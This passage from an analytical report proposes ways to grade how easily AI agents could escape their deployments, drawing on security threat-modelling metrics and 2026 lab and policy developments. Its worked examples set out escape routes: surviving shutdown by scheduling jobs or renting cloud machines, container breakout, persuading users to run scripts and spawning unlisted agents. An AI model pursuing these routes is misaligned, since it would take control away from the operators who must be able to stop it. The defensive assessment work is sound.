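The bigger difficulty for escapability is that the levels mostly describe people who have to get in first. A theft of weights has three stages:

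P(theft) = P(gets in) × P(reaches the weights, once in) × P(copies them out, once there)

Suppose an outsider's chances of getting through the three stages are 1, 10 and 50 per cent. The theft then succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts. An agent that already works inside the company skips the first stage, and if its other chances are the same, it succeeds once in 20. Spending on the company's outer defences would not reduce the agent's chance of success.

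RAND's levels include human insiders from level 3, but an AI insider differs from a human one. Background checks and the threat of prison have no obvious equivalent for an AI, which may also run as thousands of sessions at once, day and night. But a company can record everything an AI agent does, confine it to a virtual machine and switch it off without notice, which it could hardly do to an employee. Limits on outgoing traffic also slow the theft of a large model, whether by a human or an AI.

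The replication experiments showed, though, that an agent may not need its own weights to spread. Anthropic recognised part of this problem in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated human insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. One of its reasons was that the main danger from automated research was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally doesn't involve stealing weights. A company could therefore reach level 4 for its weights while its agents held far too many other permissions. A public model's weights need no protection from theft, but someone can still run the model in a well-sealed container.

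### Mythos Preview and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's hacking ability. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyber ability that could have triggered the decision. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in an update on 2 April that it remained free to take steps such as pausing even when the policy did not require them.

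Restricting access reduces the number of deployments and keeps the model from people who might order it to attack something, but it does not make each remaining deployment harder to escape. Security teams look for weaknesses, so they may even give the model more powerful tools and wider access than an ordinary customer would. For example, if Anthropic allowed 50 deployments instead of 10,000, the expected number of escapes would fall by a factor of 200, other things being equal. If each of the 50 were ten times as easy to escape, the expected number would fall by a factor of only 20.

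OpenAI's decision in August followed more directly from its framework. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its upcoming model Astra. It delayed the model. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard because it puts the burden of proof on those who believe the model is below the Critical threshold. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

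The Critical level applies to a model still in development, so it is relevant to the network where OpenAI trains and tests its models. Knowing that a model is very good at hacking is a reason to inspect that network urgently, but only an inspection can find a specific fault. One such fault, a misconfigured DNS server, led OpenAI to pause training in September, only a month after the Astra announcement.

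Anthropic went further in November. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Such a pause protects the public from misuse of those models, but it doesn't necessarily restrict their use inside Anthropic, where the company expects misalignment to matter first, according to its own policy.

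### The EU Code and the White House Accord

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, makes loss of control one of four risks that the makers of the most advanced models must assess. The others are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's newer framework has tiers for the same four risks.

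Developers who sign the Code agree to work out how a loss of control could happen, test for it, and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. They must define their risk tiers by a model's capabilities and may add its propensities and other measures, so the grade depends mainly on the model.

The assessment behind the tiers is broader. The Code lists sources of risk that developers should consider, including a model's access to tools, computing power and infrastructure, the level of human oversight, and the model's ability to replicate itself or evade that oversight. Its security measures treat a model as a possible insider that might copy out its own weights, and they include sandboxes such as virtual machines. A developer has to report any such copying within five days of learning of it. These provisions touch on most of the five parts of a deployment grade, but they set no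 common scale for any of them, so even a careful assessment of an agent's access may not be comparable with a competitor's.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was also considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In October, the US government's AI task force told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

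Under the first deadlines, the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due by 31 January 2027.

The standards are meant to set a minimum for internal controls, a term from corporate auditing for the procedures that stop people from exceeding their authority and reveal when they have. For AI agents, these controls could cover who approves new permissions, how quickly staff can cancel a key, and whether anyone keeps a list of running agents. But the standards could also require little more than a written policy and a committee to review it.

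The auditors will need something specific to check, such as how long a company takes to shut down a stray agent. Embedded evaluators could measure this. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company has begun working with such evaluators and that the Accord advocates similar steps for the whole industry. If the January standards set a maximum shutdown time, the six companies would share a threshold for controlling their deployments, which none of the three frameworks provides.

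## What security threat modelling can measure

Auditors who need something specific to check can borrow from security engineering. Security engineers write threat models, which state who or what might attack a system, by which routes and with what means. They have also tried to turn these models into numbers, some of which describe a whole installation, as a deployment grade must.

### From a drawing to a list of controls

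Threat modelling usually starts with a diagram of each program, data store and person, with arrows for the data that passes between them. The engineer then marks the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass from something less trusted to something more trusted. In an agent, one such boundary is between the text the model writes and the software that runs it as a command. At each boundary, the engineer lists what could go wrong, ranks the threats by likelihood and damage, and decides whether to remove the feature, block the threat, watch for it or accept it.

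Many engineers list threats using STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its six letters each stand for a kind of threat.

| Threat | What an agent might do |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Use a token that belongs to someone else |
| Tampering | Change build settings or its own saved instructions |
| Repudiation | Act through a shared key, so that nobody can prove which agent did it |
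| Information disclosure | Upload private files to an approved site |
| Denial of service | Use up the computing power that other work needs |
| Elevation of privilege | Break out of its container |

An attack tree works backwards from a goal to the steps that would achieve it. Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep running after a shutdown. It could schedule a job, or it could rent a machine, which takes both a cloud key and a connection to the cloud provider. The engineer adds up the hours of work for steps that are all necessary and takes the lowest total among alternatives. If getting the key takes 5 hours, opening the connection 1 hour and scheduling the job 8 hours, the goal takes 6 hours. Putting the key out of reach raises that only to 8 hours, because the agent can still schedule the job.

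*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM researchers used threat models to test two commercial products. For an assistant that fixes reported bugs, they considered one attacker who can only read the code and report bugs, and another who owns a code repository. They listed what an attacker might want from other people's repositories and from the platform that hosts the agent. The researchers reached the platform, where a poorly isolated container could read stored copies of customers' code. The developers had assumed the platform was secure enough because it had already hosted ordinary applications.

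*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents, lists five classes of attacker: outsiders, people who control content the agent reads, suppliers of tampered components, insiders, and outside services that someone has taken over. The survey treats the model's output as untrusted but includes the model's weights among the parts that the system's security depends on. To assess escapability, an engineer has to add the model itself as a sixth class of attacker, which starts inside the boundary with all the access its operator gave it.

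The Australian government now recommends something similar for laboratories. *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, advises organisations to use threat modelling to identify how agents could misuse tools, permissions or network access. The guidance is for riskier tests, in which an agent can run code or use credentials, or in which testers have switched off some of the model's safeguards. It recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and using short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and it warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. It does not apply to agents in everyday commercial use, which the broader guidance from May covers.

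### Counting the unknown flaws on a route

An attack graph combines many attack trees into one map. It resembles the reachability search for networks, but each arrow also records what an attacker needs to follow it.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a container. The agent may connect only to a package server, and a firewall blocks it from the build server, which holds the key to the company's cloud account. Both servers run the same remote-login program for maintenance. The build server accepts connections from the package server and from the machine that hosts the container. Nobody knows of any flaw in this software, and the agent has no passwords, so a scan for known flaws would find no route to the build server.

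Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, devised a measure for this situation. They do not estimate which programs have undiscovered flaws. They assume that any program reachable over the network might have one, and count how many an attacker would need:

k(asset) = the smallest d(q) among all routes q to the asset

Here d(q) is the number of distinct unknown flaws that route q uses, so a flaw that works on two machines counts once. In the example, which has the same structure as one of theirs, four main routes lead to the build server.

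| Route | Flaws needed | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Break out of the container, then attack the build server's login program | Container, login program | 2 |
| Take over the package server through its package program, then attack the build server's login program | Package program, login program | 2 |
| Take over the package server through its login program, then do the same to the build server | Login program | 1 |
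| Get past the firewall, then attack the build server's login program | Firewall, login program | 2 |

The smallest number is 1, so k is 1. The company can raise it to 2 by adding a filter to the package server that lets only staff computers log in. If the company puts the same filter on the build server, the other three routes need three flaws each, but k is still 2 because an agent that can exploit one flaw in the filter and one in the login program could use both on each server in turn. Wang and colleagues caution that none of the usual improvements, such as more varied software or stronger isolation, is certain to raise k.

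Credentials can lower k. If the package server stores a working password for the build server, one flaw in the package program is enough. If the operator gives the agent the cloud key and a connection to the provider, the agent can use the account without exploiting any flaw, so k is 0.

Calculating k exactly is an NP-hard problem, so no known method is fast for every large network. Checking whether k reaches a fixed target, such as 3, is much easier. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the measure also assumes a complete attack graph. One connection missing from the graph could make the true k lower than the calculated one.

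AI weakens the reason for trusting a high k, which is that an attacker is unlikely to have several unknown flaws at once. If an attacker has a usable flaw in any given program with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing a route that needs k flaws is pᵏ.

| Chance of a usable flaw in one program | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
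| 30% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |

Needing a second flaw makes success 100 times less likely if p is 1 per cent, but only about three times less likely if p is 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, a route would have to need eight distinct flaws to bring the chance of success below 0.01 per cent. These values of p are invented, but Trail of Bits' third round showed that AI is clearly raising the real value. The calculation also assumes that the chances of finding each flaw are independent, which is doubtful when one model looks for all of them, because a model that finds the first is probably good enough to find the next. Wang and colleagues sensibly suggest requiring a larger k when more unknown flaws are available, but nobody knows how much larger it should now be.

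### Damage weighed against effort

In k, a flaw that gives an attacker a guest account counts the same as one that gives control of the machine. The attack surface metric accounts for this difference. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) counts the methods, channels and data items through which an attacker can send something into a system or get something out. Methods are pieces of the program that handle input or output, channels are its connections, and data items are lasting files it shares with others. Manadhata and Wing (2011) published a journal version, *An Attack Surface Metric*.

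Each item contributes

damage potential / attacker effort

and the metric has three separate totals, one each for methods, channels and data. A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access an attacker must gain before using it.

For the mail server Cyrus, every method runs with privileges that Manadhata and colleagues valued at 4. They valued effort at 1 for the 75 methods that need no personal login, 3 for the 35 that need an ordinary login and 4 for the 37 that need an administrator's:

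75 × 4/1 + 35 × 4/3 + 37 × 4/4 ≈ 384

The same calculation gives about 474 for Courier, a rival mail server. The paper gives 522, which does not match its counts and weights, but Courier has the higher total either way. Cyrus scores worse on channels, 3.25 to Courier's 2.25, so the better choice depends on which kind of attack worries the operator more.

The metric adapts fairly easily to agents. Tools correspond to methods, network connections to channels, and saved memory and shared files to data. But an agent may already have access an outside attacker would have to work for. If an agent has an ordinary login for Cyrus, the 35 methods open to users require no further effort, and the total rises from 384 to 477 although the server has not changed. Data also becomes more dangerous, because an agent may follow instructions written in plain text. Manadhata and colleagues rated a data item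 partly by whether it could carry executable code, and by that standard almost any file an agent reads could deserve the highest rating.

The total does not change when unknown flaws become easier to find, because the metric does not depend on the attacker's skill. A system with the same total would then be in more danger than before, so old totals are a poor guide to what level is acceptable now.

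A more basic weakness is that the results depend on numbers somebody has to choose. Manadhata and colleagues tested this on two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, by changing the gaps between the values assigned to privilege and access levels while keeping the levels in the same order. ProFTPD scored 350 and Wu-FTPD 445 with one set of gaps, but 1,785 and 1,672 with another, which reversed the ranking. Agreeing that an administrator can do more damage than a user is much easier than deciding whether the damage is twice or ten times as great.

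The evidence for the metric is encouraging but mostly indirect, because it comes from experts' opinions and a company's severity ratings rather than counts of attacks. Of 20 experienced system administrators, 70 per cent agreed that the ratio of damage to effort indicates how likely attackers are to use an item. In 202 observations from Microsoft's security bulletins, flaws had higher severity ratings when they involved more privileges and lower ones when they required more access. The Sasser worm provides more direct evidence. It spread through a part of Windows that anyone could contact in Windows 2000 and XP. It did not affect Windows Server 2003, where Microsoft had restricted that part to local administrators.

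### Days until a break-in

An operator who knows how long it takes to stop an agent would want to compare that with how long the agent needs to escape. Time to compromise is a security metric in the same units. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues developed it at Idaho National Laboratory for industrial control systems (*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, 2005).

They assume that an attacker with a ready-made attack for one of a machine's known flaws needs about a day. An attacker without one has to find or write an attack for a known flaw, at 5.8 days per try. If that fails, or the machine has no known flaws, the attacker must wait for a new flaw or discover one. The chance of having a ready-made attack is

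P = 1 − e^(−Vm/N)

where V is the number of known flaws on the machine, m is the number of ready-made attacks the attacker has, and N is the number of known flaws in a public database, then 9,447. The expected time in days is

T = P × 1 + (1 − P) × [(1 − u) × t(known) + u × t(new)]

Here u is the chance that the attacker can't use any of the machine's known flaws, and t(known) is 5.8 days multiplied by the expected number of tries. The time for a new flaw is

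t(new) = (1/f − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8

where f is the share of flaws the attacker is skilled enough to use, and 30.42 is the average number of days between new flaws.

An expert has 450 ready-made attacks and can use every flaw, so f is 1 and u is 0 on any machine with a known flaw. On a machine with 19 known flaws, P is about 60 per cent and T is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or 2.9 days. McQueen and colleagues applied the model to a control system before and after security improvements:

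| Known flaws on the most exposed machine | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 19 (before) | 55.5 days | 2.9 days |
| 11 (after) | 79.1 days | 3.8 days |
| 0 (hypothetical) | 193.4 days | 21.0 days |

The improvements removed 86 per cent of the flaws in the whole system, but they delayed an expert attacker by less than a day because many flaws remained on the machine that mattered most.

AI could shorten the times in this table. It can give a novice an expert's skills, which cuts T from 193 days to 21 on a machine with no known flaws. It can also find new flaws faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a model finds a new flaw every day instead of every 30 and writes an attack in half a day. Then T for an expert is 0.8 days with 19 known flaws and 1 day with none, so fixing every known flaw adds about a fifth of a day instead of 18 days. Running many copies could shorten the search further,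 so an estimate in days needs to include the number of copies.

The original figures had weak support. One expert judged a sample of 20 flaws to decide how many each type of attacker could use, and McQueen and colleagues acknowledge that they had not validated their estimates. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (2018) identifies mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the model and proposes a version that uses more information about each flaw.

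The approach is still a useful supplement to k. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006), in *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System*, put expected times on the arrows of a graph, so an engineer can look for the quickest route. After the company in the example adds its first filter, all four routes to the build server require two flaws, but one might take two days and another two months. However, the 2005 model treats two machines as independent even if they share a flaw, an error that k avoids.

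### Scoring a flaw in an agent

The most commonly seen security score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a single flaw from 0 to 10. Companies use it to decide which flaws to fix first. Wang and colleagues note that CVSS rates each flaw in isolation, not their combined effect. Two flaws with moderate scores may together open a path from a container to a cloud account.

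OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has adapted CVSS for agents in a system called AIVSS. The idea is that the same flaw does more harm in an agent that can act on it. An assessor rates the agent on ten factors, scoring each 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if full.

| Factor | What earns a full score |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts on critical systems without human approval |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud services |
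| Language | Turns plain-language prompts directly into plans and actions |
| Context | Makes decisions from broad information about its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | Varies its behaviour widely, with weak safeguards |
| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory between sessions |
| Identity | Can take on different roles while running |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex groups of agents |
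| Self-modification | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

The score is then

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat] × mitigation

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation multiplier is 1 for weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 6, a working demonstration and weak defences scores 6.8 in an agent whose factors add up to 2, and 9.1 in one whose factors add up to 8. Strong defences would reduce the 9.1 to 6.1.

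OWASP recommends 0.97 as the default threat multiplier, partly because AI can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack, which shortens the time defenders have. For the same reason, a multiplier of 0.5 for a theoretical flaw looks too low if the deployed agent could write the attack itself.

AIVSS is better than CVSS for comparing agents because its ten factors cover tools, memory, identity and autonomy. But these factors add little when a flaw is severe. If the CVSS score is 9.5, they can add at most half a point together, so a limited agent and an extremely powerful one get almost the same score. The calculation also starts from a flaw's CVSS score, and a permission that is intended but too wide may not have one.

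The arithmetic has the same problem as the attack surface metric. "Absent", "partial" and "full" are ordinal ratings, with an order but no known distance between them. Suppose one agent is rated "full" on autonomy and tools, for a sum of 2, and another is rated "partial" on five factors, for a sum of 2.5, with all other factors absent. The second agent ranks as more dangerous. If OWASP had set "partial" at 0.3, the second agent's sum would be 1.5 and the order would reverse, even though both agents' ratings stayed the same. Adding the factors also gives plain-language control the same weight as control of cloud services, which seems wrong for measuring escapability.

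OWASP recognises part of the problem and warns users not to average the final scores. It tells them to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are "Critical", but to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 because it crosses from "Medium" to "High". The position of that line, however, depends on the same arithmetic. OWASP calls the 0.67 for strong defences provisional and plans to adjust it using real data. It is also working on decision trees that set a priority through a series of questions, which could avoid adding ratings. Any grade that combines several parts will face the same choice between adding ratings and using a decision tree.

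### Measures from test runs and drills

Dehghantanha's survey proposes measures that engineers can calculate from an agent's logs, a map of the system or a drill.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action rate | Share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a policy |
| Policy adherence rate | Share of the agent's actions that comply with policy |
| Out-of-role action rate | Share of actions outside what its role allows |
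| Privilege escalation distance | Fewest steps from an untrusted input to a privileged action |
| Time to contain | Time from the start of an incident to its containment |
| Patch half-life | Time until half of the vulnerable deployments are fixed |
| Retrieval risk score | Average risk of the documents the agent retrieves, weighted by how much it relies on each |
| Cost-exploit susceptibility | Expected financial loss over a set period of attack |

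The three rates depend heavily on the model's behaviour, so they mix propensity with escapability. Distance, time to contain and patch half-life are better candidates for a deployment grade. With a patch half-life of ten days, operators patch half of the remaining vulnerable deployments every ten days, so one in eight is still vulnerable after a month.

Escalation distance is easier to calculate than k, but it treats every step as equally hard. In the build-server example, the easiest route has two break-ins, although a single flaw is enough for both. An assessor of escapability would also need to measure the distance from the model, whereas the survey measures it from untrusted inputs, such as a web page. An agent with a tool for renting machines is then one step from renting one, however well its operator filters the web pages it reads.

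Time to contain is the total time taken to detect a problem, decide what to do and stop the agent. The survey suggests measuring it in drills, for example by setting off a harmless endless loop, and reporting the slowest cases as well as the median. The slowest cases matter more here because an agent that can choose when to act may do so when staff are slow to respond.

### When every part works and control still fails

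Operators can also lose control without an attacker or a software flaw. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues study such failures in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety-critical industries. STPA treats safety as a problem of keeping a system within limits, so an accident means control has failed somewhere.

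An STPA analyst first names the losses to prevent and the states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws who controls what, through which commands, and with what feedback. Next, the analyst considers how each command could become unsafe and works back to the possible causes. A command can become unsafe in four ways, which a stop order for the purchasing assistant described earlier can illustrate.

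| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is necessary | Managers leave the accounts open because purchasing would halt |
| Somebody gives it when it is unnecessary | A false alarm halts purchasing, and managers hesitate next time |
| It comes at the wrong time | The assistant has already placed its standing orders |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | Staff reopen the accounts before finding every scheduled job |

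A scan for flaws would miss everything in this table because nothing in it is broken. Barrett and colleagues expect problems of timing and duration to be particularly difficult with AI because it can act much faster than the people controlling it. The causes they list include missing safety rules, dependence on a valuable system, and a controller's mistaken belief about what the system is doing.

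Barrett and colleagues analyse a simple case, in which people control one AI system already in operation. Their analysis leaves out groups of agents, systems that modify themselves and people who deliberately undermine control. They also say that no method can guarantee finding every hazard, and they did not compare theirs with alternatives. STPA lists causes and gives no score, but an assessor could record which of the four problems a company has rehearsed.

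### Claims that a test can refute

Engineers need to know whether their controls work, but the published evidence is weaker than it looks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review of 39 papers, found that every paper on isolation or access control tested its defence on attacks its own authors had built. One reported stopping 100 per cent of high-risk commands. None of these papers compared an isolation method with an access-control method on a shared benchmark, so an operator can't tell which would stop more of the same attacks.

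Defences have done much worse when tested by people who didn't build them. The review cites ShellSieve, a program that looks for ways around lists of forbidden commands. Its developers collected 1,709 such lists from public code and found that 69.0 to 98.6 per cent were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. These lists are cruder than most of the defences in the research papers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a good reason to want outside testing, some of which public contests provide. At Pwn2Own Berlin in 2026, contestants had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use of a coding agent. They demonstrated flaws in all three products offered as targets: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

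In *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued that one successful attack proves a system insecure, but no observation can prove a system secure, because the next attack might succeed. If the top grade for a deployment meant "cannot escape", no amount of outside testing could confirm it. The claim that a precaution is necessary can't be refuted either, since that would require a system known to be secure without it. Lists of recommended precautions therefore tend to grow, because people have little basis for removing anything.

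Herley's objection is correct about absolute claims, but a grade can support narrower, comparative claims, which are testable. For example, Trail of Bits' tests support the claim that Firecracker is harder to escape than the engineer's usual virtual machine, at least for the agent in those tests. Wang and colleagues set out to rank networks because they accepted that nobody could measure the likelihood of unknown flaws.

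Conditional claims can also be tested. The claim that every route to the build server needs at least two unknown flaws follows from the company's map, and anyone can refute it by finding a connection that the map leaves out. An operator could also report that a named model, given 12 hours per attempt, failed to escape in 100 independent attempts. That result would put the model's true success rate under those conditions below about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

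## Combining the parts into one grade

An operator may know that a specific model failed in 100 attempts to escape one deployment, but still not know how that deployment compares with another. Comparing them requires a common scale that covers network access, credentials, persistence, replication and human dependence together. Several groups published scales or guidance for AI agents in 2026, but those scales grade other things.

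### What existing schemes grade

In February the Institute for Security and Technology proposed warning levels for loss of control, modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised attempts to obtain resources. The level depends on where people have seen these indicators.

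| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls that no longer work, with harm on a large scale |

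This scale describes the state of the world, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on its current level. It can help an assessor judge how likely models are to attempt an escape. But a company could give an agent an administrator's key and an open internet connection without changing the level, as long as nothing had gone wrong yet. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with timing, since the systems involved may already be widely used by level 4.

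Australia's AI Safety Institute sorts systems of interacting agents into three tiers by how much governance the agents are sure to share (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). In the "singular" tier, one organisation governs every agent. In the "federated" tier, several organisations follow agreed rules on a shared platform. In the "open" tier, agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole.

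The tier helps show who could stop an agent. A company can switch off every agent in a singular system, but in an open one it may need help from strangers. An assessor should therefore record the tier next to the stopping time. The tier does not measure escapability, though, because a company that governs all its agents can still give them too much access.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) suggests that banks keep a register that sorts AI agents into tiers by their autonomy (the number of steps they take between human checkpoints), how reversible their actions are, and how far the damage from a failure could spread. An agent that makes irreversible payments with little review belongs in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both use the same model.

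Two of those three dimensions measure damage, so the tier is most useful for deciding how good an escapability grade needs to be. If an action could cause harm that is both irreversible and greater than the bank will accept, the proposal requires the bank to either withhold the permission entirely or send the action through a separate process with its own authorisation and no AI agent, even if monitoring and recovery plans are in place.

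*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes the ProofAgent Index, which combines four scores from 0 to 100 to judge whether an agent is ready for use. The scores cover the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and working context, legal compliance, and the organisation's ability to control it over time. Good behaviour in tests raises the behaviour score, but a grade for how easily a model could escape has to assume that it is already trying to.

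Canada's national AI safety institute has also published guidance on containing agents. University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* calls it a playbook that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk. Kervin (2026) says in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* that it explains how to restrict agents' access and limit the damage if something goes wrong. Adaptable guidance suits organisations with different needs, but outsiders can compare grades only if every organisation uses the same definitions.

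### Five ratings that should not be added up

The trial grade below is an illustration that nobody has tested on real deployments. The first step is to rate each of the five parts from 0 to 3, where a higher number means an easier escape.

| Part | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | No connection, and nobody carries files out | No permitted destinations, but only software separates it from a connected machine | A short list of permitted services | Most of the internet |
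| Credentials | None | Short-lived and for one narrow task | Lasting, or for several services | Can create accounts or rent machines |
| Persistence | Nothing survives a session | Saved files in one known place | Saved files and scheduled jobs, all on a list | Files, jobs or accounts that nobody has fully listed |
| Replication | Cannot start another agent | Can start a limited number on the operator's machines | Can start any number there | Has the files or keys for a copy that could run elsewhere |
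| Human dependence | A person approves or carries out every outside action | A person approves the risky ones | Works unattended, and stopping it costs little | Works unattended, and stopping it would halt important work |

Adding the ratings together can give a badly misleading total. Imagine a research machine in a locked room with no network connection. It holds an open-weight model, powerful processors, old administrator passwords and many scheduled jobs that nobody has listed, and an important project depends on it. Its ratings are 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, for a total of 12. A connected office agent rated 2 on all five parts totals only 10, even though it has several possible ways out and the research machine has none.

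Giving network access more weight doesn't solve the problem. Let w be its share of the total weight, with the other four parts sharing the rest. The research machine then scores

3 × (1 − w)

A deployment rated 1 for network access and 0 for everything else scores w, the weight on network access. It should rank above the research machine because it has a barrier that could fail, and this requires w to be more than three quarters. But then an agent with open internet access and nothing else (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) scores 3w, which is more than the 3 − w of an agent rated (2, 3, 3, 3, 3). The second agent should rank higher because it might have an administrator's key and permission to contact a cloud provider, so no choice of weights gets both comparisons right.

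Multiplying the ratings gives the research machine zero, as it should. However, it also gives zero to an agent with open internet access and no credentials, which could still use the many servers that require no login. None of these formulas distinguishes the things an escape needs together from those it can do without. A good rating on one part protects the operator only if every escape route depends on that part.

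### Grading the easiest route

An assessor can instead list the complete routes out of a deployment and grade the easiest one. A complete route starts from what the agent can already do and ends with the agent acting or running without authorisation, somewhere its operators can't promptly stop it. Marchand and colleagues point out that operators deliberately let these agents run code inside the container, so getting in is not an obstacle. A container flaw that gives the agent nowhere to go is only part of a route, and so is a cloud key the agent can't use.

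The assessor must state how capable the model is. The examples here assume a model that can solve every SandboxEscapeBench scenario at least once in five attempts and work on one task for 12 hours. For each route, the assessor then goes down the list below and stops at the first description that fits.

| What the route needs | Grade |
|---|---|
| Only access that the operators gave the agent | Open |
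| Only failures that are common or that such a model usually causes, such as a careless approval or an old unpatched flaw | Weak |
| One uncommon failure, such as an unknown flaw in up-to-date software | Guarded |
| Two or more uncommon failures with no shared cause | Layered |

The deployment gets the grade of its easiest route, and the assessor reports this grade beside the five ratings. If the assessor finds no complete route, the result is "no route found", which anyone can refute by finding one. An Open route needs no unknown flaws, so its k-zero-day count is 0. However, the grade also accounts for human mistakes, which that count leaves out.

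This method avoids adding ordinal ratings, as AIVSS does, though it still depends on judgement about what counts as common. It also ignores the number of routes. If a deployment has ten independent routes and each has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The assessor should therefore say how many routes share the lowest grade. An operator who closes one of ten similar routes achieves very little, though the work might look impressive in a report.

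### Three deployments

The first example is a chat assistant that does calculations in a new temporary container for each request. It has no credentials, and a separate firewall blocks the host machine's outgoing traffic. To get out directly, the assistant would need an unknown flaw in the isolation software and another in the firewall, so this route is graded Layered.

The assistant could also try to persuade a user to run a script on the user's own computer. The assistant's work never calls for this, and the script would have to find a suitable processor or a key to a hosted model there. That route is Guarded and sets the overall grade, so a stronger container would not change the grade. The grade is for a single conversation. A service with millions of users provides many more chances, so the service as a whole might deserve a Weak, as might an assistant that routinely gives people scripts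 to run.

The next example is a coding agent in a process sandbox on a programmer's laptop. It can read most files, including one with a key that can rent cloud machines, and it can download packages from a few approved sites. The programmer can approve a command to run outside the sandbox. One careless approval is enough for the agent to use the key, so the grade is Weak. People in Yan's study approved about 40 per cent of excessive actions when reviewing them one by one. If a programmer approved dangerous commands at that rate, and each decision were independent, the chance of approving at least one of three requests would be 78 per cent. Programmers may well do better than Yan's participants, who did not work in software, but an assessor would want evidence of that.

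Listing the routes also shows which fix would work. Blocking the sandboxed agent from reading the key would improve its credentials rating but not its grade, because a command run outside the sandbox could still read the key. Moving the key off the laptop would help more, because if someone carelessly approved such a command, the agent would still be on a machine its owner can turn off and would need another way to keep running.

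The last example is a research agent inside an AI company. It runs experiments for days at a time on a large computing cluster, shares storage with other agents and has long-lived keys for several internal services. It can start any number of jobs, and nobody keeps a full list of what is running. The agent could use its existing permissions to start a second agent, which the company might not find for weeks. This deployment's grade is Open, even if its internet connection is well protected.

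| Deployment | Network | Credentials | Persistence | Replication | Human dependence | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat container | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Guarded |
| Coding agent | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 | Weak |
| Research agent | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 | Open |

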